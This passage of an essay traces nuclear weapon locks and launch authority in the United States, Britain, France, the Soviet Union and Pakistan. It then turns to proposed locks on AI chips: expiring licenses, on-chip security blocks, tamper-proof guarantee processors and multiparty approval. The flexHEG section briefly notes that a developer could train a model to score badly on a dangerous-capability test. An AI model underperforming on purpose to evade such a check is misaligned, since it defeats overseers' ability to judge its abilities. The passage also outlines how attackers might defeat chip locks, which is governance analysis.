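Whom the lock restrains on a bomb under an allied aircraft depends on who has the code. If the custodian standing next to the bomb knows it, the lock stops the pilot and any thieves who take the bomb without the custodian, but not the custodian or someone who points a gun at the custodian. If only a headquarters in Europe has the code, the lock also restrains the custodian and the whole unit, but the commanding general can still unlock the weapon. If only Washington has it, the lock restrains the general too. Each step up restrains more people, but the code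 has to travel further in a war.

Wiesner called this a problem of communication and management that could be very simple or very complex. He thought the simplest form of the system would work wherever a headquarters could already send an order to fire. Using different numbers for different weapons would limit the damage if one number leaked, but the right number would then have to reach the right weapon in the middle of a war.

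### The order and the unlock code

A crew needs the order, the unlock code, and a way to check that the order is genuine. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) describes how the American system transmits them.

The president talks to advisers on a secure line and chooses an option. The Pentagon's war room, which is listening in, then asks for a code from a card known as the "biscuit", which the president or a military aide carries. This code proves that the caller is the president but cannot unlock anything. The war room writes the launch order, which is shorter than a tweet, and sends it directly to the crews over several channels. The order gives the war plan, the strike time, the unlock code and an authentication code, which the crews compare with one in their safe.

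It is therefore wrong to say that the president carries "the nuclear codes", which Knight-Boyle calls a common misconception in *All the King's Weapons*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his card for months, and after Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, the FBI recovered Reagan's card from a hospital trash can. A stranger who found either card could not have unlocked a weapon with it. The greater danger was probably that, without it, the president would have struggled to prove his identity in a crisis.

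Sending the order and the unlock code in one message deals with the old military worry that the order might arrive without the code. But it also means that anyone who can write a valid message can give the crews everything they need. According to Blair, crews assume that an order with matching codes came from the president, even though only the war room and its alternate command centers hold those codes. The codes show that the message came from a code holder, but the crews have to trust the code holder that the president approved it.

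Submarines have a further check. Blair writes that if an order came without any earlier increase in alert, they would surface to confirm it.

### Too many code holders or too few

Each additional code holder could misuse the code, or an enemy could get it from them. But if very few people hold it, an enemy could disable the whole force by killing them, without hitting any weapons. Strategists call an attack on a country's leadership "decapitation". The United States would have little time to prevent one, since missiles can reach it in about 30 minutes from the other side of the world and in about 15 from a submarine nearby.

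A simple calculation shows the conflict. Suppose that n headquarters each have the full code. Each has a chance s of surviving an attack, and a chance q that someone there misuses the code during some period. If all these events are independent, then:

P(at least one code holder survives) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

P(misuse) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ n × q

The table uses invented values, with s at one half and q at one in 1,000. In its last row, each headquarters has only part of the code, and any two can combine their parts.

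| Arrangement | Chance that the code survives an attack | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| One headquarters | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Four headquarters, each with the full code | 94% | about 4 in 1,000 |
| Ten headquarters, each with the full code | 99.9% | about 10 in 1,000 |
| Four headquarters, any two needed | 69% | about 6 in a million |

Giving the code to four headquarters instead of one makes it much more likely to survive, but quadruples the risk of misuse. Requiring two of the four to cooperate almost removes that risk. It also lowers the chance of survival, because two headquarters would have to survive instead of one, and they would have to be able to reach each other.

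The assumption of independence makes both columns too optimistic. An enemy would try to hit every headquarters at once, and two generals who saw the same false warning could easily make the same mistake.

The United States has settled on a small number of command centers and made some of them hard to hit. Knight-Boyle describes two fixed ones, at the Pentagon and at Strategic Command in Omaha, each with aircraft that can take over its work. One of the Pentagon's backup aircraft is always ready to take off within minutes. Strategic Command's backup can launch Minuteman missiles if the underground launch centers are out of action, so it presumably carries the codes needed to launch them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the network supporting the president's authority over nuclear weapons includes 250 separate systems.

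### Permission in advance

A president can also prepare for decapitation by predelegation, which means giving commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Eisenhower began it in April 1956, when he allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. The country had almost no early warning at the time, and the president had no efficient way to get an order to the forces. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders order nuclear use in response to a major attack if they had no time or no means to contact the president.

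According to Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch nuclear weapons at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Eisenhower worried about giving away too much of this authority. He wrote parts of the instructions himself and asked his secretary of defense to brief the commanders so that they all understood the instructions the same way.

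Feaver and Geers see advantages in predelegation. It keeps the chain of command legal because the instructions replace the order the president would have given. The alternatives also have serious problems. The constitutional line of succession could be too slow, and it might end with a cabinet member who knew nothing about the war plans. If command instead passed automatically to the next surviving officer, several people might end up acting as president as communications failed and came back. Predelegation also costs almost nothing, while a communications network that could survive any attack would be very expensive.

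Advance permission to use nuclear weapons fits badly with locks, because a commander who is supposed to act after Washington has been destroyed cannot wait for Washington to send a code. Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander must already have everything needed for a legitimate launch order, and that a PAL must not get in the way. The commander can therefore make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain of command. The president's permission is conditional, but the codes work whether or not the conditions are met. The lock still restrains crews and custodians, while the main restraint on the commander is personal integrity.

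General Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command before Power, showed how weak this restraint might be. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The instructions Eisenhower approved two years later were for responding to an attack, not for striking first. Power, whose stability worried one of his own generals, told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons.

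Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place while he was ordering locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. Bundy had warned him in January 1961 that a commander who faced a substantial Soviet military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. During the Cuban missile crisis, Norstad had prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. So the government was tightening physical control over custodians and crews while some generals kept wide discretion.

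The public knew little about any of this. In the 1964 election campaign, Senator Barry Goldwater suggested giving local commanders authority over small nuclear weapons. President Johnson answered that no president could "divest himself of the responsibility for such a decision". Standing orders code-named Furtherance then provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the orders, and he agreed. The new orders told commanders to answer a conventional attack only with conventional forces, and made the nuclear response less automatic.

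Even Congress could not find out who had this authority. *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975), a Congressional Research Service study for a House subcommittee, concluded that the president could delegate the decision almost without limit, but could not establish whether any president had done so. Its best public evidence came from Earle Partridge, who chaired one of the 1961 studies of locks. He had told *The New York Times* in 1958 that the air defense command could fire a nuclear weapon without the president's specific approval.

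Knight-Boyle writes that later presidents cut predelegation back until none was left. The last formal authority, for the air defense of North America, apparently ended in 1992. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her that officials gradually recognized that the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning and communications also made predelegation less necessary. Feaver and Geers, more cautiously, say the public does not know whether any predelegation still exists. Her account is plausible, but the relevant documents are secret and earlier official statements on the subject were not very informative.

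### The president as the adversary

Once predelegation had ended and missiles and submarines had codes, the president controlled nuclear weapons about as completely as the hardware allowed. Sole authority had been the policy for much longer. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, traces it to August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority. The National Security Council made this formal policy in September 1948. No statute grants the president sole authority, although Truman's White House once claimed that one did.

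Truman wanted to restrain the military. He said in 1948 that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. At first, civilian custody enforced this policy, because the military did not have the bombs. But by January 1961 the country had more than 18,000 nuclear weapons, and the military held about 90 percent of them. The policy then depended largely on obedience, until locks provided some physical enforcement again.

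A PAL cannot stop a president who wrongly orders the use of nuclear weapons, because the president's order releases the code. By design, it also takes away some of the physical power that subordinates once had to use the weapons without the president, which leaves much more power in the presidency. Blair regarded this centralization as a virtue of the American system, and civilian control as a principle that the country must never compromise. But he also thought the system could let a "demented commander-in-chief" start a nuclear war that nobody could stop.

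Locks are not to blame for most of this danger. Eisenhower could order a nuclear strike in 1956, when the weapons had no coded locks. A PAL also does not force anyone to obey, since a crew with the right code can still refuse to turn its keys.

But the system makes refusal by the crews unlikely to work. Officers in an underground launch center have almost no information about why an order was given, and matching codes make the order look legitimate. Stopping a launch would also require many of them to refuse. Two votes are enough to launch a squadron's missiles, so six of its ten launch officers could refuse and the launch would still go ahead, as Knight-Boyle points out. The officers in the war room are best placed to stop a president, because they can refuse to send the codes.

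Former officials disagree about whether they would. Kehler thinks it implausible that the officers would simply comply if a president called without warning and asked for a nuclear strike. He expects they would ask what was happening, bring in senior advisers and refuse an illegal order. Greg Weaver, who used to work on nuclear policy for the Joint Chiefs, is also not very worried about a president who loses his mind on an ordinary day. He sees much less protection against one who behaves erratically during a war, when it is easier to argue that a strike is legal.

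Such assurances did not convince Blair. The war room normally sends the order straight to the crews, and the head of Strategic Command would receive it at the same time as they did, so an order to stop would almost certainly come too late. The generals had also promised to refuse only illegal orders, without saying clearly what would make one illegal, and a terrible order may still be legal. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) says that advisers may give the president advice but must then transmit the order and carry it out.

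Senior officials have at least twice tried to add their own check on a president's nuclear orders. In 1974, late in the Watergate scandal, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told military officials to consult him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before acting on a nuclear order from President Nixon. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him if such an order came in the last days of President Trump's first term. These precautions may have been sensible, but neither Schlesinger nor Milley could legally veto an order, and the officers would not have had to wait for their approval.

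Many people believe such a veto exists. In April 2026 a retired CIA analyst claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped Trump from accessing the nuclear codes during a meeting about Iran. The International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026) reported that the claim had no corroborating evidence and conflicted with established procedure.

### Should anyone else have to approve?

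Speed is the usual argument for leaving the decision to one person. Experts estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to respond to an incoming missile attack, and Blair puts it at six or less in some cases. A second official might be dead or out of reach by then. This worry is realistic, since Blair reports that in exercises and in real alerts over foreign missile launches, key advisers often failed to join the emergency call in time, and sometimes none did.

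Supporters of sole authority also argue that requiring two officials to agree could weaken deterrence, because an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate. And they object that a secretary of defense with a veto, unlike the president, would be unelected.

The case for requiring a second approval is that one person can be ill, drunk, badly informed or wrong. The military does not allow an airman to be alone with a nuclear weapon, yet the president can order the use of thousands without anyone's agreement. Knight-Boyle mentions Nixon's heavy drinking and Kennedy's strong pain medication. In a poll published in 2023, 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. The war with Iran revived the debate in 2026. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned that Trump had many of the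 psychological characteristics that might lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely.

The argument from speed is strong for retaliation but much weaker for a first strike. Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. When the president wakes the military, there is usually time to consult someone else. The difficult cases are in between, such as when an enemy seems about to launch but has not yet done so.

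Most proposals therefore apply only to first use. The best known, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would ban spending on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. U.S. Senator Ed Markey introduced it in January 2025 with six cosponsors, and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a House version the next day.

The bill defines a first strike more broadly than its title suggests, as any nuclear attack that the president orders before the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally. Read literally, this would rule out launching while enemy missiles were still in the air. It would also rule out retaliation if either official was dead or unreachable, unless the law allowed a deputy to stand in. Blair objected to an earlier version for other reasons,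 arguing that Congress might take too long to act if an attack seemed imminent and that, once it had authorized a strike, the president could still make a terrible decision later in the crisis.

Markey also drafted an amendment, the U.S. Senate's *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (2025), that would add the restriction to the annual defense bill. The two bills were still in committee in mid-2026, according to two tracking pages, WTFVote's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) and PolicySoup's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025). They will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

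Other proposals would involve fewer people. Representative Scott Peters introduced a bill in May 2025 that would require the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that an order for a first strike was valid and legal. Two national security scholars, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, had earlier proposed that the secretary certify the order as valid and the attorney general certify it as legal, except when the country was under attack. Blair considered their proposal one of the strongest of its kind, partly because it would also help against hackers who faked a presidential order.

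Knight-Boyle doubts that any of these would work well. Officials might argue about whether the country was already under attack, and a secretary might be a poor check on the president who chose them. It is also unresolved whether Congress may impose such a rule, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available while nuclear weapons exist, and that only eliminating them would remove the risk. That seems too pessimistic about first strikes, where an hour's delay would often do little harm, but it is more persuasive about retaliation.

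These proposals would change who has to approve a strike, but the war room would still have the codes. If a president ignored the new rule, an officer there would have to enforce it by refusing to send them. Congress could in theory also require a second official to hold part of the unlock code, so that the lock would stop a president who acted alone. But the same lock would apply to retaliation, so the United States could not respond to a surprise attack unless the second official was also alive and reachable.

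## Controls in Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Pakistan

If governments choose controls to match the adversary they fear, countries whose fears differed from those of the United States should have chosen different controls. Britain gave its own nuclear weapons only to British crews and had little reason to expect a coup. France had an army revolt in 1961, Soviet leaders were wary of their generals, and Pakistan's army seized power in 1958, 1977 and 1999. These fears explain some of the countries' choices, but Britain left out locks partly because its navy took offense at them.

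### Britain

British missile submarines have no coded lock to stop a crew from launching without the government's approval. The BBC program *Newsnight* reported this on November 15, 2007, and contrasted Britain with the United States, Russia and France, where a crew needs a code from outside the submarine. According to the World Socialist Web Site, the program described the lack of a lock as deliberate policy.

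The Ministry of Defence did not deny it. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) quotes the ministry as saying that PAL-type safeguards "are not relevant" to Trident submarines because so many people take part in a launch. The commanding officers would first have to be satisfied that the prime minister had given the order, and key members of a crew of 150 would then have to work together. The US Navy relied on much the same argument until the 1990s.

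This argument is reasonable for a submarine, but it does not explain the controls on the Royal Air Force's bombs, which Britain withdrew in 1998. Schneier (2007), in *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod*, quotes the BBC's description of how to arm one. The person arming it opened a panel with a thumbnail or a coin, set the yield and the height of the explosion with an Allen key, then put a bicycle lock key into a switch and turned it 90 degrees. There was no code or second key, so one person could arm the bomb alone.

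Schneier, a security specialist, notes that most of the protection was procedural. Procedures may have been enough to stop a British airman with colleagues nearby, but they were much weaker against thieves, the danger that worried Smith (2007) in *British nukes were protected by bike locks*. The RAF also kept some of these bombs in West Germany, where the United States was putting coded locks on its own bombs.

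Service tradition seems to explain much of Britain's resistance to PALs. The BBC found documents showing that Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, had recommended PALs in 1966. The Royal Navy replied that it would be invidious to suggest that its officers might disobey clear orders. American officers had made the same complaint, but Kennedy overruled them. Cost was probably not the main obstacle, since the American program in NATO had been fairly cheap and covered far more weapons.

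The navy also had a better reason to object. Britain normally has only one missile submarine on patrol, and a surprise attack on London could kill everyone able to send it a code. Each submarine carries a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions for that situation. The letter would be useless if the crew needed a code from London, and a lock would hardly restrain a crew that had the code on board. Here Britain did choose its controls with an adversary, the Soviet Union, in mind, and fear of a Soviet attack was a reason to leave the lock out.

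### France and the 1961 test

The usual example of a nuclear device almost falling into rebel hands comes from France. In the popular version, four generals in Algeria, then under French rule, rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle, and French scientists rushed to explode a test device before the generals could get it.

The generals' revolt began on the night of April 21, 1961, and the test, called Gerboise verte, took place on April 25. Jadaliyya also places the test that spring, during the revolt. Some accounts give the year as 1960, which may come from confusion with an earlier uprising in Algiers in January 1960, a few weeks before France's first nuclear test.

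The story goes back to a two-page article that Donald Brennan published in 1968, which relied largely on one unnamed participant. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) describes how people then embellished it with each retelling. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at RAND, at one point concluded after talking to French officials that it had never happened. RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) leaves open whether the French government moved the test forward to keep nuclear material from the rebels.

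The French analyst Bruno Tertrais has since pieced together a fuller account from memoirs, interviews and official records. He found that the French did hurry the test, but only partly to keep the device from the rebels.

Before the revolt, officials had put the test off until May 1 because the device needed more work. De Gaulle heard about the revolt early on April 22 and moved the test forward the same day. General Maurice Challe, a rebel leader, then telephoned General Jean Thiry, who was in charge of the test, and asked him to keep the bomb for the rebels. Thiry hesitated for about a day.

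Some troops at the desert site sympathized with the rebels, so the site's commander kept the armored units out in the sun on the pretext of an exercise. A heavily guarded but empty convoy set off for the test tower while an engineer drove the nuclear part of the device there in a small Citroën. Thiry went ahead with the test despite blowing sand. The explosion was only about one kiloton, while the designers had expected 6 to 18. The generals had given up about four hours earlier, but nobody at the site knew.

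De Gaulle seems to have mainly wanted to show who was in charge. His defense minister and two other officials later said so, and he could have had the device destroyed at once if he had feared its capture. The people at the site were more worried, because they thought the rebels might use it for blackmail. The rebels would have struggled to use it as a weapon, since it was designed to be assembled by machinery in the test tower and not to be moved afterward.

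France had no lock on the device, but it had separate chains of command, with the test team reporting to Paris and depending on Algiers only for supplies. This helped de Gaulle, but the arrangement existed before the revolt, so it cannot have been made out of fear of these generals.

Later French controls fit the pattern better. Since 1964 a special unit of the gendarmerie, the military police force, has guarded the weapons and answered to the defense minister instead of the commanders who would use them. France also adopted launch codes. President François Mitterrand left them at home in a suit in May 1981. French secrecy makes it hard to tell how far these controls were a response to the events of 1961.

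### Soviet custody and command

For years the Soviet Union kept its warheads away from the people who would fire them, much as the AEC had once done with capsules. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the nuclear industry stored and assembled the weapons for the first decade. In 1958 a separate branch of the Ministry of Defense, the 12th Main Directorate, took over. It kept the warheads in its own depots and would have fitted them to missiles or loaded them onto aircraft only after a high-level order. Soviet bombers did not stand alert with nuclear weapons aboard. (Western accounts have often said that the KGB, the security service, had custody of the warheads, which is hard to square with this history.)

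This made it harder for a rebellious general to use nuclear weapons, but that may not have been the original purpose. According to Podvig, control was centralized at first because the early weapons were complex and came in parts that only specialized crews could assemble. Soviet planners also expected a long crisis before any nuclear war, with time to take warheads out of storage, while American planners wanted weapons ready within minutes.

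The Soviet Union also made exceptions when it needed weapons ready. Ships' crews took custody of their nuclear torpedoes and missiles, and from the second half of the 1960s missile crews took custody of the warheads in their silos. Around this time Soviet designers began work on a new command system, aiming to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

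In peacetime, the resulting system physically cannot carry out a launch order until the leadership sends a "preliminary command" that lets the order pass through the communication channels. Podvig thinks that the Soviet leader, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff all had to take part in the call about this command, and that the Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone. American codes do not provide this check on the person at the top.

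Checks of this kind depend partly on people who can recognize a bad order. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty of the missile force's command centers an order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one recognized the order as a mistake. The remaining center obeyed and put its unit on alert, which was still far from a launch.

The evidence for locks on the weapons is harder to reconcile. Podvig says only that the early weapons had no blocking devices like PALs and that these came "much later". In September 1991 the Los Angeles Times reported a comparison of American and Soviet safeguards in which Blair and a colleague named Pavlov said that all Soviet long-range weapons, on land and at sea, had electronic locks that needed codes from the leadership. Other writers maintain that Soviet submarine commanders were technically able to launch without outside help until the early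 1990s, which Blair disputed. Some of the disagreement may be about terminology, since the newspaper called these locks "permissive action links" but described codes for firing the weapons, which sounds more like a lock on the launcher than on the weapon.

### The coup of August 1991

The Soviet Union also relied on separate services to watch one another. This arrangement failed in August 1991 because the heads of two of those services, the defense minister and the chairman of the KGB, joined the same plot against President Mikhail Gorbachev.

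On August 18 the plotters cut off all communications at Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea. The officers with his "nuclear suitcase", a portable terminal for authorizing a launch, were supposed to obey only him. But the security guards who controlled access to him had orders to isolate him. The next day a colonel got the KGB's permission to fly the suitcase to Moscow. Gorbachev was without it for about 73 hours, and at some point the plotters had all three of the country's suitcases.

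The plotters may not have been able to do much with them. According to The Moscow Times, General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, said he had changed the codes and made all three useless. The newspaper also distinguishes the codes that authorize a launch from those that enable it, and concludes that military commanders had more power than the politicians. Blair told the Los Angeles Times that three senior commanders had agreed to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He found it unsettling that so much had depended on individual officers.

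The breakup of the Soviet Union brought a different danger, closer to Wiesner's fourth objective. In January 1990, nationalists in Azerbaijan reportedly attacked a nuclear weapons unit near Baku. When a crowd blocked a runway to stop bombers from taking the weapons away, one crew fired its cannon into the concrete to scare people off. The evidence for these events is patchy. Moscow soon withdrew tactical weapons from most of the other republics, evidently preferring to move them rather than rely on any locks they had.

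Long-range missiles were harder to move. After Ukraine became independent in 1991, some officers in charge of missiles there swore allegiance to the new state, and its government ordered a study of how to bypass the launch codes. Ukraine reportedly never gained the ability to arm the warheads, and the last of them went to Russia in 1996. If so, the codes probably kept a government from arming the warheads for years, which the first American locks in Europe were not guaranteed to do.

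### Offering locks to rivals

A country is safer if its rival's weapons are hard to misuse, so it has a reason to share its locks. Histories of the PAL often say that the United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. In the agreement the two countries signed that September, each pledged to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, with whatever measures it considered necessary, according to a summary by PNND, a network of legislators. Neither had to accept the other's equipment. The offer may have encouraged the Soviet Union to develop locks, but Soviet designers had started working to prevent unauthorized launches before 1971.

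In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American dealings with Moscow, China and Pakistan to explain why such sharing works in some cases and fails in others. He argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. Engineers can copy a simple lock once they know the idea. An advanced PAL is part of the weapon's design, and much of the skill needed to build one is tacit, meaning that people learn it by working together rather than from a manual. Sharing one therefore requires close contact and trust between the two countries' scientists, and both sides risk revealing secrets about their weapons.

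China's case fits this argument. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China was eager to learn about nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security, having come late to all of them. But when China asked for help with PALs in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused for fear of revealing too much about American weapon design.

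After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might get hold of Pakistan's weapons. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect them, with equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. Many government experts had wanted to offer PALs as well. Others shared the Clinton administration's fear, and in the end the Bush administration decided the law did not allow the United States to offer them.

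Pakistani officials were wary because they suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off their weapons. They could not easily have ruled this out. Advanced PALs are meant to be able to ruin a weapon, so a buyer would need the full design to be sure that nobody else could trigger this, and the full design is what the seller most wants to keep secret. Foreign buyers of AI chips with built-in locks could face much the same problem. A lock might have made Pakistan's weapons safer from terrorists, but fitting it would also have taught Americans a lot about the weapons and could have left them more vulnerable to the United States.

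A country also has reason to hesitate before offering locks to a rival, because good locks could let the rival spread its weapons out more safely, as General Stevenson had hoped to do.

Sharing only the general idea avoids most of these problems, because the other country can build a lock it trusts. Pakistani officials say they have developed their own codes, though outsiders cannot check how good these are. Pakistan is also believed to store its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, and a military organization called the Strategic Plans Division screens staff and guards the sites.

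These measures make sense against terrorists and disloyal insiders, but they would do little to stop the army's leaders, who have overthrown the government three times. This is probably because the army designed the controls, which reflect the fears of the generals who hold the weapons. When the military ruler Zia ul-Haq died in 1988, the new president, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, kept the nuclear program's secret files instead of giving them to the elected prime minister, and he handed them to the military when he had to leave office in 1993.

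## Locks proposed for AI chips and data centers

An AI chip works for anyone who has it and can power it. American export rules limit who may buy the most powerful chips, but the seller has no way to switch off a chip that a buyer smuggles to someone else. A compute lock is a technical control that would stop AI chips from working, or from running a particular job, without authorization.

Most compute locks exist only as designs. The controls in use today mainly report where chips are, or let data center operators stop work on their own machines.

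### Licenses that run out

An operating license is a digital permission that a chip must renew to keep working. Thieves can block an "off" signal by keeping a stolen chip off the internet and shielding it from radio signals, but a chip that needs a license stops when no new one arrives. Engineers call this a deadman's switch. The person or body that issues the licenses is the keyholder.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal in which a chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expires. A job that normally takes a day would then take more than three months. Intel already sells processors with a similar lock, which customers can pay to remove from extra features. But Intel's lock is meant to stop customers who haven't paid, and a smuggler or a foreign government would try much harder to break a lock on AI chips.

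The quickest way to add a license check would be through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip's basic functions. James Petrie, a researcher who has designed several compute locks, proposed this first because it could use security hardware that chips already have. But in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), he warns that attackers with physical access might need to defeat such a lock at only one point.

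### Thousands of small locks on each chip

Petrie's newer design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block performs a simple task that the chip can't do without, such as sending data in one direction or another, and each needs its own license:

1. The block generates a nonce, a long random number that it uses only once.
2. The chip sends the nonce to the keyholder, probably through the chip's owner.
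3. If the keyholder approves, it uses a secret private key to sign a license for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which is a permanent part of its circuitry.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero, the block stops doing its task.

The public key can check signatures but cannot create them, so attackers who take the chip apart find no secret that would help them. The nonce prevents them from reusing an old license. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block's license were renewed twice a day for five years, the keyholder would issue about 36 trillion licenses. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would be about one in 10 trillion trillion.

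The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so thieves who unplug a chip to move it lose its remaining allowance. A data center that keeps running is harder to stop, because the keyholder can refuse the next license but must wait for the current allowance to run out. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a network failure does not shut down legitimate users, but this would make the lock a poor emergency stop.

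The blocks would take up very little of the chip. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors. For 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million / 80 billion = 0.5%

This estimate of the space required is rough because it leaves out the circuits that would carry nonces and licenses around the chip. The space would still be small if the true figure were several times higher. The design work is probably a bigger obstacle, because engineers would have to make sure that no useful calculation could bypass the blocks.

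The keyholder would also need to sign a billion licenses at each renewal for a data center with 100,000 of these chips. Software would have to do the signing, so any human decision would be about which chips or customers to approve.

The main adversary Petrie names is a well-funded non-state group, such as a secret billion-dollar project with hardware experts. A more ambitious aim is to resist a government that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. In both cases, the lock is meant to prevent unauthorized use of at least 10,000 chips, so unlocking a few in a laboratory would not mean it had failed.

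The large number of blocks should make physical tampering harder. To use a chip, attackers would have to disable more than half of its blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. For 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, that means at least 50 million successful alterations. The most common tools for editing circuits with an ion beam are too coarse for the tiny features of advanced chips.

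Adding more blocks helps much less if they all share a flaw. A weakness in the signature method or a stolen private key could let an attacker unlock every chip. Petrie therefore recommends using different keys for different batches of chips and mixing several kinds of block, including one that needs no cryptography.

In that version, the block and the keyholder share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly license has to contain 50 of them. After five years, an attacker who had recorded every license might know half the secret. To forge a new license, the attacker would have to guess the other 25 or so bits, which have about 34 million possible combinations. Trying them all at one guess a second would take about a year, and a correct guess would license that block for only one more month.

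An attacker might also want to disable the chips instead of unlocking them. If the attacker destroyed every copy of the private key, nobody could issue licenses and the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup adds another target to guard.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

A license lock lets a chip run or stops it, but it can't distinguish a dangerous job from a harmless one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that could tell them apart. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned the work.

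In a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, the AI chip and its memory sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record, encrypt or block it. It can also sign statements about what the AI chip has done. By combining records from many chips, a developer could prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or how the model works.

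The owner could use the device only to prove such claims, or the device's firmware could also enforce rules. The rules might require a license for any job above a certain size, keep a chip from running outside an approved region, or stop training when a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues concede that the last rule would be hard to enforce, because a developer could train a model to do badly on the test.

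If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the device's secrets, including the private key it uses to sign statements. The chip can then no longer sign evidence of its work. The mechanism could also blow many microscopic fuses and ruin the chip, much as some nuclear weapons disable themselves.

Petrie and colleagues aim the enforced rules at terrorists, who may not care about punishment, and at powerful states, which can resist it. They want the enclosure to withstand even a highly motivated government. They also want rival governments to trust the device, so the design would be public and open to inspection.

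To reassure buyers, the design would not let anyone trigger the self-destruct mechanism remotely. But the guarantee processor could require a firmware update every three months or so and block the chip if none arrived. Whoever issued the updates could stop the chip by withholding one. In practice this is another operating license, so a buyer worried about a foreign off-switch would have reason to worry about it too. Much depends on who controls the updates, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments.

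Ansari points out two engineering problems with the guarantee processor. It is a single point of failure, which Petrie's design avoids by using thousands of blocks. It also has to handle all traffic between the chip and the outside world, and nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip down.

### Limits on connections between chips

A cheaper idea is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results. Under one proposal, a chip would have fast connections only to a fixed group of approved chips, and all its other data would go through a link slower than one gigabyte a second. No one would need to hold a key after the sale. The limit is meant to stop a buyer who acquires chips in small lots and joins them into a large cluster.

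This lock could become obsolete before anyone builds it. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using machines on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small compared with the leading ones, but the methods are improving quickly.

### Approval from several parties

Under multiparty control, a large training run could begin only after several parties had signed for it with their own keys. The parties might be governments, or a company and its regulator. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Some proposals would require every party to sign, giving each a veto. Petrie and colleagues also consider requiring only a majority, so that one government could not block everyone else.

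One adversary here is a keyholder, such as a government that wants to start a dangerous run without telling the others. An outsider who stole only one key could not start a run either.

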